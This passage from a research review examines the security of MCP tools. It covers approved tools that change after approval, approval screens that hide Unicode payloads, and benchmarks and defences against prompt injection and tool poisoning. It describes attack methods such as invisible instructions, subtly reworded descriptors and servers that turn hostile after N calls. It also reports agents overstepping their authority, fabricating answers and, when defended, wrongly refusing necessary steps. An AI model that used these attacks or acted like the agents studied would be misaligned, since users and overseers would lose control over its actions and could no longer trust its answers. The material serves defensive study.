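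*ProbeID*, which presents a method of identifying tools by their responses to test calls, measured how those responses change over time. The study installed 16 published servers and recorded their exact versions. It called 59 read-only tools, saved the answers, and repeated the identical calls eleven times over 77 days. Because some tools' answers vary from one call to the next, the study made each call three times at the start and counted a later difference only if it exceeded that variation. It scored differences from 0, for matching answers, to 1.

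Seven tools changed even though every server's recorded version stayed the same. Three of the tools belonged to a weather server and returned new weather data, as they should.

The fourth tool recommends pages from the documentation of Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Its answers drifted steadily away from the originals, with a score of 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 by day 55. Two other tools on the same server did not change at all. The researchers attribute the drift, based on the logs, to the documentation service that the tool queries, but they did not find out what changed there.

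The last three tools changed when the researchers had to reinstall four servers between the first day and the twenty-second. They installed the same server versions, but those servers depend on a development kit that accepts a wide range of versions of an argument-checking library. The reinstallation fetched a version of that library that formats its error messages differently. *ProbeID* does not identify the earlier version, because nobody had recorded it. Pinning a server's version therefore keeps the provider's own code the same, but not necessarily the libraries that code loads, and it does not control any outside service the code calls.

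The researchers left out three further tools whose answers had changed for reasons unrelated to the servers. Two belonged to a test program that failed on every call. The third listed the folders it was allowed to read, and its answer changed after someone renamed a folder on the test machine.

The 12% figure (7 of 59) is a poor estimate of how often tools change in a way that matters. Three of the seven were working as intended and three had changed only their error messages, which leaves one tool with an unexplained change in content. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of them. But the test could easily have missed something worse. It covered only read-only tools that needed no login, from publishers chosen partly for their reputation. Ten of the tools whose answers never changed had returned only errors. A server that secretly copied data elsewhere, as postmark-mcp did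 with email, could have given the same answers throughout.

### Why the rates do not combine

The percentages in these studies cover different populations and periods, so averaging them would not give a meaningful rate of change. The census figure of 51.1% covers servers with several versions over up to eleven months, Bharti's 11.9% covers all servers present on a starting date over 30 days, and *ProbeID*'s 12% covers individual tools over 77 days.

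Studies of tool changes measure different parts of a tool, which can change separately. A provider can reword a registry description without touching the software, or move a server to a new host without changing its description or responses. The code can also change while the descriptor stays the same, as Kim and Kang found in two releases of the reference server for the version-control system Git.

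About a fifth of all servers had changed in the census, and a similar share had changed after 89 days in Bharti's panel. These results are not independent, because both studies draw on the same registry and largely the same months, so many of the changes they count are the same events. The registry has also grown since the summer. Wang and colleagues counted 49,562 entries on 24 October, more than twice the number in the August census. If new servers are still the most likely to change, the summer rates may be too low for the current registry.

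The relevant figure for a client that pins descriptors is how often live remote servers change theirs, but no study has measured this across the registry. PromptArmor came closest, finding that 37% of the ready-made connectors in its collection changed in about six weeks. By comparison, only 3.3% of registry descriptions changed over 30 days. A developer who relied on the registry figure could greatly underestimate how many alarms a pinning client would raise.

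## What client software does when an approved tool changes

When a provider changes a tool, the model gets the new descriptor the next time the client fetches the tool list. The MCP specification lets the client keep relying on the user's old approval.

### What the specification requires

The current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, changed how clients learn about new descriptors. In earlier revisions, a client and server began with a handshake and could then keep a session open. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both, which makes the protocol "stateless", meaning that each request carries everything the server needs to answer it. Any running copy of a server can now handle any request, according to the project's release post. This makes large services easier to run, but during a gradual update a client may fetch a descriptor from one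 version of the server and send the call to another, as in Kim and Kang's GitHub example.

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommended (SHOULD) that a server that had declared support for change notifications send one whenever its tool list changed. Under the protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client now has to open a stream and name the kinds of notification it wants, and the server is forbidden (MUST NOT) to send any other kind. A client that never subscribes receives no notice of tool changes. A hostile provider can also omit the notification, because sending it is only a recommendation.

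The notification signals that the client's saved copy of the tool list is out of date, but doesn't describe the change. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), each tool list comes with a lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, during which the client can reuse it. A notification ends that lifetime early. The provider can still change its tools at any moment, since the lifetime is a "freshness hint, not a guarantee". A client may also fetch the list early if a call fails unexpectedly, such as when the server rejects the arguments. Waiting for a failed call would not reveal a tool that has started to accept additional arguments, because the old calls still work.

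None of these rules concerns consent. The Model Context Protocol specification's page on tools advises that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop", but on 26 November 2026 it still had no rule that a changed descriptor needs a new approval. The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) included a broader principle, that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". The principle does not define when an approval expires. A developer could read it as requiring a new approval, because a user who approved the old descriptor has not understood the new one, or could equally read it as satisfied by a single approval.

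Some clients may not fetch the new tool list. In a thread on Cursor's user forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user blamed this partly on the specification, which they thought implied but did not state that clients should fetch the list again. The Model Context Protocol project's caching proposal does state this, as a SHOULD. Ignoring the notification would not protect the user from a rug pull, because the model would keep using the old descriptor while the provider's new code handled its calls.

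Most remote servers have not moved to the new revision. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues sent test requests without logging in to their sample of 1,000 registry entries and could identify the protocol version of 549. Of those, 72.9% showed only the older protocol, down from 79.7% of the visible group a month earlier. To receive notice of changes from most servers, a client therefore has to support both the old notifications and the new subscriptions.

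### How far to trust a provider's safety labels

Besides labeling a tool read-only, a provider's annotations can mark it as destructive, safe to call twice, or able to reach outside systems. If a tool has no annotations, the client should assume that it is not read-only, is destructive, is unsafe to call twice, and reaches outside systems. A client may skip the confirmation box for a read-only tool, so if a provider falsely labels a tool read-only, the user may not get a chance to refuse the call.

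The rule that clients MUST consider annotations "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers" is a compromise. The Model Context Protocol project says that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during review how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

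This rule gives little protection against a rug pull, because the false label would come from a server the user has already accepted. The project observes that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed and make no finer distinctions afterwards. It recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever a developer needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. In March 2026 it was discussing five proposals for new annotations or related features. More labels would let clients write finer rules, but a provider could falsify those labels too.

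Web pages can now also offer tools through a browser interface called WebMCP, without the user installing anything. In *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Montti (June 2026) reported Google's Chrome guidance that attackers can manipulate agents through the tools the agents are built to trust. A site's owner can change a page between visits, so an agent that returns to the same address may find different tools there.

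### Eight products in September 2026

*SchemaCaps* surveyed what three software development kits (SDKs), four applications and one security scanner do when an approved tool's input schema widens, meaning that the tool accepts arguments it would have rejected before. The survey covers the software as it stood on 30 September 2026.

To test the clients they could run, the researchers built a server with a file-reading tool. Mid-session, the server removed a restriction that confined the tool to a sandbox and added an argument for a web address, but kept the tool's name and description the same. The server then sent a notification of the change, and the researchers had each client fetch the new tool list and make a call that only the new schema would accept.

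| Product | Basis for the finding | Response to a wider input schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Run, source code read | Sends the wider call, with no comparison of old and new |
| MCP Python SDK | Run, source code read | Sends the wider call |
| Vercel AI SDK | Run, source code read | Silent by default; an optional detector reports a change |
| mcp-scan (scanner) | Run, source code read | No warning, because it compared only descriptions |
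| VS Code, agent mode | Source code read | Keeps the approval, which follows the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| Cursor | Documentation | Could not be determined |

The researchers could determine how six products behave when an approved tool changes, and none of them asks for approval again. The evidence is strongest for development kits, which ordinary users never see. A kit leaves much of the approval process to whoever builds an application on it, so the tests of the three kits mainly show that developers have to add a check themselves or, with Vercel's, switch one on. An example in the official Model Context Protocol kit for Python responds to a change by fetching the tools again and printing their names. A developer who copied it would have seen the same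 name before and after the test server's change.

The researchers didn't run any of the four applications. They read the source code of VS Code and, for Claude Code, relied on documentation, which may differ from what the program does. Claude Desktop and Cursor are closed products whose documentation doesn't cover the case, so either might ask for approval again when a tool changes. A July 2025 fix made Cursor ask again when someone edits the command that starts a server. But a remote provider can widen a tool's schema without changing that command, so the fix doesn't show whether Cursor would ask again in that case.

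VS Code and Claude Code both tie permission to a tool's name, as Cursor did with its server entries before the fix. This matters most for users who have told the client to stop asking about a tool, because they won't see the first call that uses the new argument before it goes through. Someone who still approves each call might notice an unfamiliar web address among the arguments. The survey covered only wider schemas, but a permission that depends on the name alone would also remain in force after the tool's description was rewritten.

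Many applications don't require approval for tool calls, so there is no approval to renew when a tool changes. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers, all from GitHub repositories with at least ten stars. Only 37.2% hold a tool call until someone approves it, while 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off and 90.8% log at least part of what happens. A log can help explain a theft afterwards, but it doesn't stop the call. The study used a language model to classify the applications and counted each one equally, so the share of users who have an approval step could be much higher or lower.

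### What an approval screen leaves out

Asking the user to approve a tool again helps only if the screen shows what changed. The specification does not require the text on the screen to match the text the model receives. In July 2026, *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* tested how much the two texts can differ.

Its author, Mohammadreza Rashidi, wrote a malicious server that used eight techniques. Most put hostile text in a tool's description, input schema or error messages. One gave a tool the same name as a trusted tool, and another changed a tool's description after the tool was approved. Rashidi also wrote the client, which passed the server's text through a simple keyword filter and a simulated approval screen.

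All eight techniques put hostile material into the text that a client would give to a model. Four got past the filter, which looked for commands combined with sensitive terms such as "password". A careful reader could have seen seven of the eight on the simulated screen. The eighth used valid text characters that ordinary fonts do not draw, so the screen showed only a short, harmless description, while the data for the model also contained the hidden instruction.

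The experiment did not include a language model, so it shows that the instructions can reach a model, but not that a model would obey them. Rashidi did not test any released client either, but knew of no mainstream client that displays or rejects such characters. Real screens may also hide text that the simulated one displayed. In the Invariant Labs experiment with Cursor, for example, the dialog left out the stolen key, even though it was ordinary text.

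Rashidi also reports that the protocol did not force a new approval for any of the eight techniques, but only one of them changed a descriptor after approval, so only that one is relevant here. The result confirms that the protocol allows a client to continue without a new approval, which is also clear from the specification. It does not show how many clients do so.

The results were identical when Rashidi rebuilt the server with each of three Python libraries, so a fault in one library is an unlikely cause. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the same client evaluated every result, the hostile text came from one shared file, and server libraries are meant to deliver descriptors as written.

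Fixing one of the two weaknesses Rashidi describes does not fix the other. A client could ask for approval after every change and still show a description that looks identical to the old one, while a client that shows every character accurately gives no protection against a later change if it never displays the new text. Rashidi therefore recommends that clients ask for approval again when a descriptor's hash changes and visibly mark any character the screen cannot draw.

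### The case against asking every time

The main argument for letting an approval stand after a tool changes is that people stop reading prompts they see too often. If nearly every change is routine, users learn to approve them all and will probably approve a malicious one too. The prompt then adds work and shifts blame to the user without making anyone safer. *SchemaCaps* warns that even its own rule, which triggers fewer prompts than flagging every change, would "invite rubber-stamping". The Model Context Protocol project reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. If an agent runs overnight, a compulsory prompt would also stop it until someone answers in the morning.

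The strength of this argument depends on how many prompts a user would see, which can be roughly estimated from PromptArmor's figures. One change every nine minutes from mid-May to the end of June comes to about 7,400 changes among 2,517 connectors, or roughly three each. If the client asked after every change, someone with ten average connectors would see about four prompts a week. If it asked only about rewritten tool descriptions, of which PromptArmor counted 1,127, the same person would see four or five in the whole six weeks. Most connectors did not change at all, so many users would see fewer prompts and a few would see far more.

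Four prompts a week is far fewer than the approvals a coding agent can request in an afternoon, so fatigue is a stronger argument against confirming every call than against confirming every change. At the same rate, though, a company with 300 connectors would face more than a hundred changes a week.

Showing fewer prompts would not help if users can't judge the ones they get. A changed description may run to several paragraphs, and a new argument may mean nothing to someone who doesn't program. *SchemaCaps* did not test its prompts on people, and it lists studying how many they would find unnecessary as an open problem.

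## Experiments with injected instructions

In a controlled test, researchers write the hostile text themselves, run an agent many times and count how often it obeys. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, and puts an attacker's instructions in some of the tool results it reads. MCPTox (2025) did the same for descriptors, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. The most vulnerable of its 20 models, OpenAI's o1-mini, did what the attacker wanted in 72.8% of cases. Since then, fixed collections of known attacks have become too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests for that reason, and laboratories now also use attacks from public competitions and automated attackers that practise against a model. Most of the newer tests concern tool results, so there is less evidence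 on descriptors.

### Altered descriptors that give no orders

In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues simulated a company's assistant with six tools for searching internal documents, retrieving files, sending mail, editing a calendar, reading protected files and running commands. The model chose one tool for each request. The attacker could change the tools' descriptors but not their code.

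These descriptors contained only a slight change of emphasis, whereas those in Invariant Labs' demonstrations contained explicit instructions. For example, the description of the document search tool gained a phrase about giving priority to information about employees. Honest providers also write this way. The researchers found similar wording in about a quarter of 420 descriptors from public examples and templates, so a filter that rejected such phrases would reject many harmless tools.

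The study compares tool poisoning and rug pulls with a third attack, shadowing, in which a malicious descriptor changes how the model interprets the legitimate tools listed beside it. Shadowing was blocked most often, in 75% to 97% of attempts depending on the model, compared with 59% to 73% for rug pulls and 42% to 60% for tool poisoning.

The study tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and a model it calls LLaMA-3.5, although Meta's public releases went from 3.3 to 4. It reports "1800+" runs but doesn't break them down by model or attack. Its statistical tests on response times imply 500 observations in one case and 4,000 in another, so the precision of any single percentage is hard to judge.

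The researchers then added three defences. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered a descriptor since it was registered. A second language model checks descriptors for suspicious intent. Simple rules block risky patterns when the agent makes a call.

| Defence | Runs with an unsafe call | Harmless calls blocked | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 36% | 7% | 4.79 s |
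| Signed descriptors | 29% | 9% | 5.12 s |
| Rules at the time of the call | 27% | 14% | 5.51 s |
| Vetting by a second model | 22% | 19% | 5.91 s |
| All three | 15% | 22% | 6.53 s |

Together the defences prevented more than half of the unsafe calls, but they also tripled the number of harmless calls that were blocked. If an assistant made fifty harmless calls a day, about eleven would fail, up from three or four. Most of this increase comes from the second model, which is also the most effective single defence. The share of harmless calls it blocked is uncertain, because another table in the study lists 28.2% rather than 19%. The study's "task success" figure is 100% minus the share of harmless calls blocked, so it does not measure how much work the agent finished.

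In a rug pull, the changed descriptor should fail the signature check every time, yet 15% of these runs still ended in an unsafe call with all three defences switched on. Jamshidi and colleagues do not explain how those descriptors passed. A provider that signs its own updates could produce a valid signature for a hostile version, but nothing in the study shows that this happened.

Attackers face a trade-off too. Changing about three tokens in a descriptor led the model to choose the malicious tool in 19% of runs, and changing about twelve raised that to 34%, but the defences caught the longer changes more often. Descriptors tuned against one model kept 61% to 77% of their effect on another, so an attacker does not need access to the victim's model. An automated search that reworded the user's request cut GPT-5.3's block rate for tool poisoning from 60% to 45%, but an attacker who controls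 only a descriptor cannot change that request.

The model chose a malicious tool in 11% of runs when given a plain request, and in 7% or 8% when told to reason in steps or review its own answer. But according to the same study, longer chains of reasoning led to more unsafe calls. This evidence is too mixed for a developer to safely choose a prompting style from it.

The 36% cannot all be attributed to the attacker, because the study gives no rate of unsafe calls with the original descriptors, and agents often take more data than they need without any encouragement. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models 648 tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. Even without an attacker, the most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, for instance by searching a manager's mailbox to improve a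 draft email. The tasks were designed to tempt the agent, so these rates do not describe everyday use. But the behaviour is very close to what the altered descriptors encouraged, and without a comparison run using the original descriptors, nobody can tell how much the new wording added.

### Recent models and hostile tool results

For newer models, the most comparable figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Its attacks come from public contests in which people tried to hijack agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked across several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money while it is coding, calling tools or operating a computer through its screen.

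Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports results on 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts was 1.0%, down from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. Nearly all the successes came when the model operated a computer through its screen. For tool use, the closest of the three settings to the agents discussed here, the fifteen-attempt rate was 0.0%.

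OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives a fifteen-attempt rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, on a slightly different set of 1,810 attacks. In OpenAI's internal tests, which use an automated attacker, Astra resisted 99.79% of hostile tool results and other outside text, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

The gap between 1.0% and 8.5% is large, but neither model was tested alone. Gray Swan ran Fable 5.1 with classifiers that hand some requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 23% of the time. OpenAI's figure is for a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks written for a particular model work better on it. This makes the comparison between the remaining models fairer, but it also means that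 none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 were written for it.

Neither company reports how many ordinary tasks the agent completed during its injection tests. An agent that stopped at anything unusual would get an excellent score. Neither card gives a separate rate for hostile text in descriptors, and Anthropic says its additional injection detectors, called probes, inspect tool results.

### One attempt, many attempts and attackers that learn

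If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been 38% and 99%.

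The prediction is too high because successes cluster in the scenarios that are easy to attack, while attacks on others hardly ever succeed. The compounded daily rate of registry changes is too high for the same reason. Suppose attacks always succeed in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine. The average success rate is then 10%, however many attempts the attacker makes. If each attempt instead had an independent 10% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed in 79% of scenarios. The single-attempt rate is the same in both cases, so a published rate for one attempt cannot be converted into a rate for many without knowing how successes are distributed across scenarios.

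The formula also assumes that the attacker never improves, but an adaptive attacker studies each failure and changes the next message, which raises p. Anthropic tests this with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trains Shade on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones. Without the probes, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

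Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer, on more varied attacks, and tested it on the same models and scenarios. Its success rate against Fable 5.1 was 56.87%, and it broke 38 scenarios. The success rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47% against Claude Sonnet 5, and from 2.68% to 90.93% against Claude Opus 5. The ranking of the models also changed, since Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the first version of Shade and much worse against the second.

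Anthropic traces all of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 to requests that the classifiers had passed to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifiers had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and these may have included the hardest attacks. In any case, users get the combined system, and its safeguard against misuse for hacking had made it more exposed to prompt injection.

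Switching on the probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The probes helped a lot against an attacker with only a few tries but very little against one with two hundred.

In a separate test of 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 29 attacks succeeded against the unprotected Fable 5.1. None succeeded with "auto mode", which adds a second classifier that checks the agent's actions before they take effect. If those scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, zero failures in 110 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.7%. Red-teamers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and had not adapted them to the new defences.

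### Training a model to resist injections

Developers can train a model to stay with the user's task by using conversations that contain injected instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that ignore the injection. In preference training, it sees two answers to the same conversation, a good one and one that follows the injection, and learns to favour the good one. SecAlign++, a recent defence from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, uses preference training.

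Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found that such training can teach a model to ignore guidance in tool results that it ought to follow. In their example, a user asks the agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. The service sends a verification code, which the agent can fetch with its tools. The original model fetches the code and completes the change, but the defended model stops and asks the user for the code.

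The researchers attribute this to imbalanced training. The training examples often show that following text in a tool result is wrong and seldom show that it can be right, so the model can easily score well by ignoring all guidance from tools.

Their own method, RAISED, was released in October 2026 and is meant to correct the imbalance. A frozen copy of the model generates small tasks, many of which require the agent to act on something in a tool's output. The copy solves each task and then, without seeing the user's request, writes hostile text to insert into the tool results. A second copy, the student, learns to give the same answers whether or not the hostile text is present.

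More exactly, let qᵢ be the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token at position i of its answer, given the clean conversation. Let pᵢ be the student's probabilities at the same position, given either the clean or the injected version. Training minimises

Σ D(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The student never learns a rule that tool results are suspect. It learns that the hostile passage should make no difference, while the legitimate guidance stays in both versions.

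The researchers tested the method on several small open-weight models. The table shows their results for Gemma-4-12B. The figures for the two trained defences are averages over three training runs. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which outside content may include instructions that the agent must follow to do its job.

| Defence on Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks done, no attack | AgentDojo: tasks done under attack | AgentDyn: tasks done, no attack |
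| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (a filter) | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% | 60.0% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 60.0% |

SecAlign++ and RAISED stop almost the same share of attacks, but SecAlign++ lowers performance on ordinary tasks by seven points on AgentDojo and sixteen on AgentDyn. The loss is larger on AgentDyn, where tasks depend on guidance from outside content, as the researchers' explanation predicts. The filter more than halves successful attacks, but an agent under attack finishes far fewer tasks with it than with no defence. The attack success rate doesn't measure that loss, so the filter would look like a clear improvement by that measure alone.

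Preference training does not reduce performance on every test. On WorkBench, a test of office tasks without attacks, Gemma scored 66.0% with SecAlign++ and 55.9% without it. SecAlign++ also slightly increased the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that a second model, Nemotron-3-Nano, completed. The evidence that defensive training can make a model refuse a necessary step suggested by a tool is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes agents less useful in general.

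RAISED's creators tested it only against fixed attacks, which they wrote or chose without adapting them to the defended model. Anthropic writes that such collections "can provide a false sense of security". The attack success rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% to 19.47% when the attacker improved, which shows how far a rate of around 1% can move. RAISED also copies the original model's behaviour on clean conversations, including its mistakes, so it would not fix the overreach that Cao and colleagues measured.

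### Deciding the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, limits what an injection can change rather than relying on the model to recognise it. One model takes the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls before it receives any tool results. In the invoice example, the program would find the March invoice, look up the accountant's address and send the email.

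A second model handles the untrusted text. It can extract an address from a contact record, for example, but it cannot call tools or add steps to the program. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it applies rules, such as one that forbids sending a private file to an address taken from a stranger's message.

A hostile instruction in the contact record therefore cannot make the agent delete files, even if the attacker rewords it two hundred times, because no step in the program deletes anything. The attacker might still corrupt a value, such as the accountant's address. Protection then depends on how good CaMeL's rules are, and someone has to write them for each tool.

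CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. SecAlign++ also lost seven points on Gemma, but the tests used different models. CaMeL also guarantees something about the agent's sequence of actions, whereas training only lowers the failure rate.

The loss would probably be larger on tasks like those in AgentDyn. A planner can include a step to fetch a verification code if it expects one, but not a step that it learns about only from a tool's reply, such as filling in a form that the service has just started to require. Both approaches can fail on the password example, because a trained model may wrongly refuse the tool's guidance and a fixed plan may have no step for it.

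Fixing the plan early also does little against tool poisoning, because the planning model has to read the tools' descriptors before it writes the program.

### From laboratory rates to risk in use

The harm a user can expect from prompt injection depends on how often the agent encounters hostile text, how often it follows the instructions in that text, and what it is then able to do. Laboratory tests measure only how often the agent follows the instructions. Anthropic's browser test, for instance, used scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack. Google's scan of web pages counted hostile text but not the agents that read it, so its count cannot simply be multiplied by a laboratory success rate to estimate how often attacks succeed in practice.

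Real attackers usually know less than Shade does about how the victim has set up the agent, and two hundred failed attempts may attract attention. For these reasons, Anthropic calls its stronger coding test a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday danger. But an attacker who does not need to reach a particular victim can send the same message to many people. If a message worked 0.07% of the time and a thousand agents read it, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success, assuming each agent's chance of obeying was independent.

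Automated attackers may also miss attacks that people would find. In a post about its browser agent, Anthropic writes that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at discovering creative attacks. Even if Shade rarely succeeds against an agent, a determined person could succeed more often.

Results from one benchmark do not reliably predict results on another. In the tests by Dhouib and colleagues, the undefended Gemma obeyed 1.0% of the basic attacks in InjecAgent, an older benchmark, and 39.5% in AgentDojo. The undefended Nemotron obeyed 26.7% and 11.7%, respectively. A company choosing the more resistant model would therefore pick a different one depending on which benchmark it used, and its own tools and tasks may resemble neither benchmark.

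Published rates also apply only to the product configuration tested. Anthropic runs its probes in many of its own products, but a developer who builds a separate client cannot assume the same protection. All of these tests gave the model recognisably hostile or suggestive text. They do not cover a server that behaves well for a time and then returns false data in the correct format, which TrustShiftProbe was built to study.

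## Experiments with tools that change behind the same descriptor

When a provider changes what a tool returns but not its descriptor, the descriptor's hash stays the same and an injection filter may find nothing to flag. Rostamzadeh and colleagues measured how agents cope when this happens mid-task. *ProbeID* gives the client a way to detect such changes by rerunning stored test inputs and comparing the tool's answers with those it gave at approval.

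### A server that turns hostile mid-task

In Rostamzadeh and colleagues' test suite, TrustShiftProbe, an agent works with a single server that counts the agent's calls and starts altering its results at call N. Only the count triggers the change, so a reviewer who tries the tool fewer than N times sees nothing wrong. N varies from task to task, sometimes at random, and each session allows at most 15 calls.

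The suite has 360 tasks, 90 in each of four areas: financial analysis, navigation, browser automation and code repository management. GPT-4o wrote the tasks, along with the true and false values used to distinguish correct answers from deceived ones. The attack succeeds if the agent's final answer contains the false value, and fails if the agent answers correctly or says explicitly that something looks manipulated. Sessions in which the agent never used the tool after the switch don't count.

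The researchers tested six models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok-4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash. The attack succeeded in 69.5% of sessions overall, ranging from 60.2% with GPT-5 to 74.1% with GPT-4.1. With SHIELD, a monitor the researchers designed, the overall rate fell to 42.7%. The table shows the results by what the server does after it becomes malicious. Figures marked "about" are simple averages over the six models.

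| What the server does | Attack success, no monitor | With SHIELD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns empty results or times out | about 99% | about 99% |
| Omits restrictions that a fully authorised reply would contain | 94.3% | 40.0% |
| Omits privacy or safety labels | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Returns genuine data about the wrong entity | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Reverses the meaning or order of results | 87.9% | 38.3% |
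| Shifts values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Imitates a failure in software it depends on | about 53% | about 37% |
| Collects secrets in pieces over several calls | about 24% | about 12% |
| Tries to obtain secrets in one step | about 9% | about 7% |

The first row inflates both totals. An agent that receives an empty reply can't give the right answer, and SHIELD can't restore data that the server withheld. The study's definition of disruption includes unavailable answers, which is probably why the disruption rate hardly changes in that row even though SHIELD detects the problem and stops the agent. The simple average of the other eight rows falls from about 66% to about 36% with SHIELD.

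For the user, an agent that admits it has no data is much better than one that invents some. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools in 2,100 runs with four agents. Agents tended to report the failure honestly when a tool refused outright, but when a fault returned partial data, they asserted a made-up answer in up to 38% of runs. An empty list falls somewhere between a refusal and partial data, so the 99% could include many honest reports of failure.

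Some of the other attacks also give the agent little chance of detecting them. If a server removes the label that marks a field as confidential, and the agent has no other source, nothing in the reply shows that the label existed. A high success rate in that row therefore reflects the agent's lack of information as much as its gullibility.

### Corrupted answers and stolen secrets

The agents usually accepted false content but usually refused to help steal secrets. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training against prompt injection, which teaches a model to ignore commands hidden in a tool's output but doesn't cover false data that contains no command, such as a wrong share price. This explanation is plausible and fits the low injection rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report for recent models, but the study did not test it.

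The average theft rate also combines very different results for different models. When the server collected secrets in pieces, it never succeeded against GPT-5 but succeeded in 54.8% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.8. All the secrets were dummy tokens.

The two attacks that remove labels and restrictions succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers class them as both corruption and theft, because the agent then reveals information it should have withheld. The agents were much better at resisting instructions to fetch a secret than at noticing that a warning was missing.

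### Whether the honest phase disarms the agent

Rostamzadeh and colleagues write that a first-call version of the same manipulation is "far easier to refuse", and they take the 69.5% as direct evidence that the honest phase makes the agent less cautious. But they report no run with a server that was hostile from the first call. Their model of the attack includes that case (N = 0), and they list varying when the switch happens as a next experiment. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the honest calls contributed to the result.

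There is some evidence that agents accept false results from a tool even if it hasn't first given them correct ones. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from a web search, a code executor and a second model that summarised documents, without an initial phase of correct results. The models repeated the false search result 68.0% of the time on average when it was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and 12.6% of the time when it was an unrelated value, such as the number 11.

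The similarity between 68.0% and 69.5% is not meaningful, because the tasks and most of the models differ. The result does show that a tool with no record of honest answers can mislead an agent most of the time. An honest phase might still make agents easier to mislead, but measuring that would require running the same tasks with and without it.

Models may pass on false tool results mainly for reasons other than a lack of suspicion. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the code executor returned a wrong number and the model passed it on. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of those runs for one model and 96% for the other. Yet across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user. When six of the models were told to verify conflicting results by using tools again, the share of wrong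 code results they adopted fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, but the share of false search results fell only from 75.4% to 70.0%.

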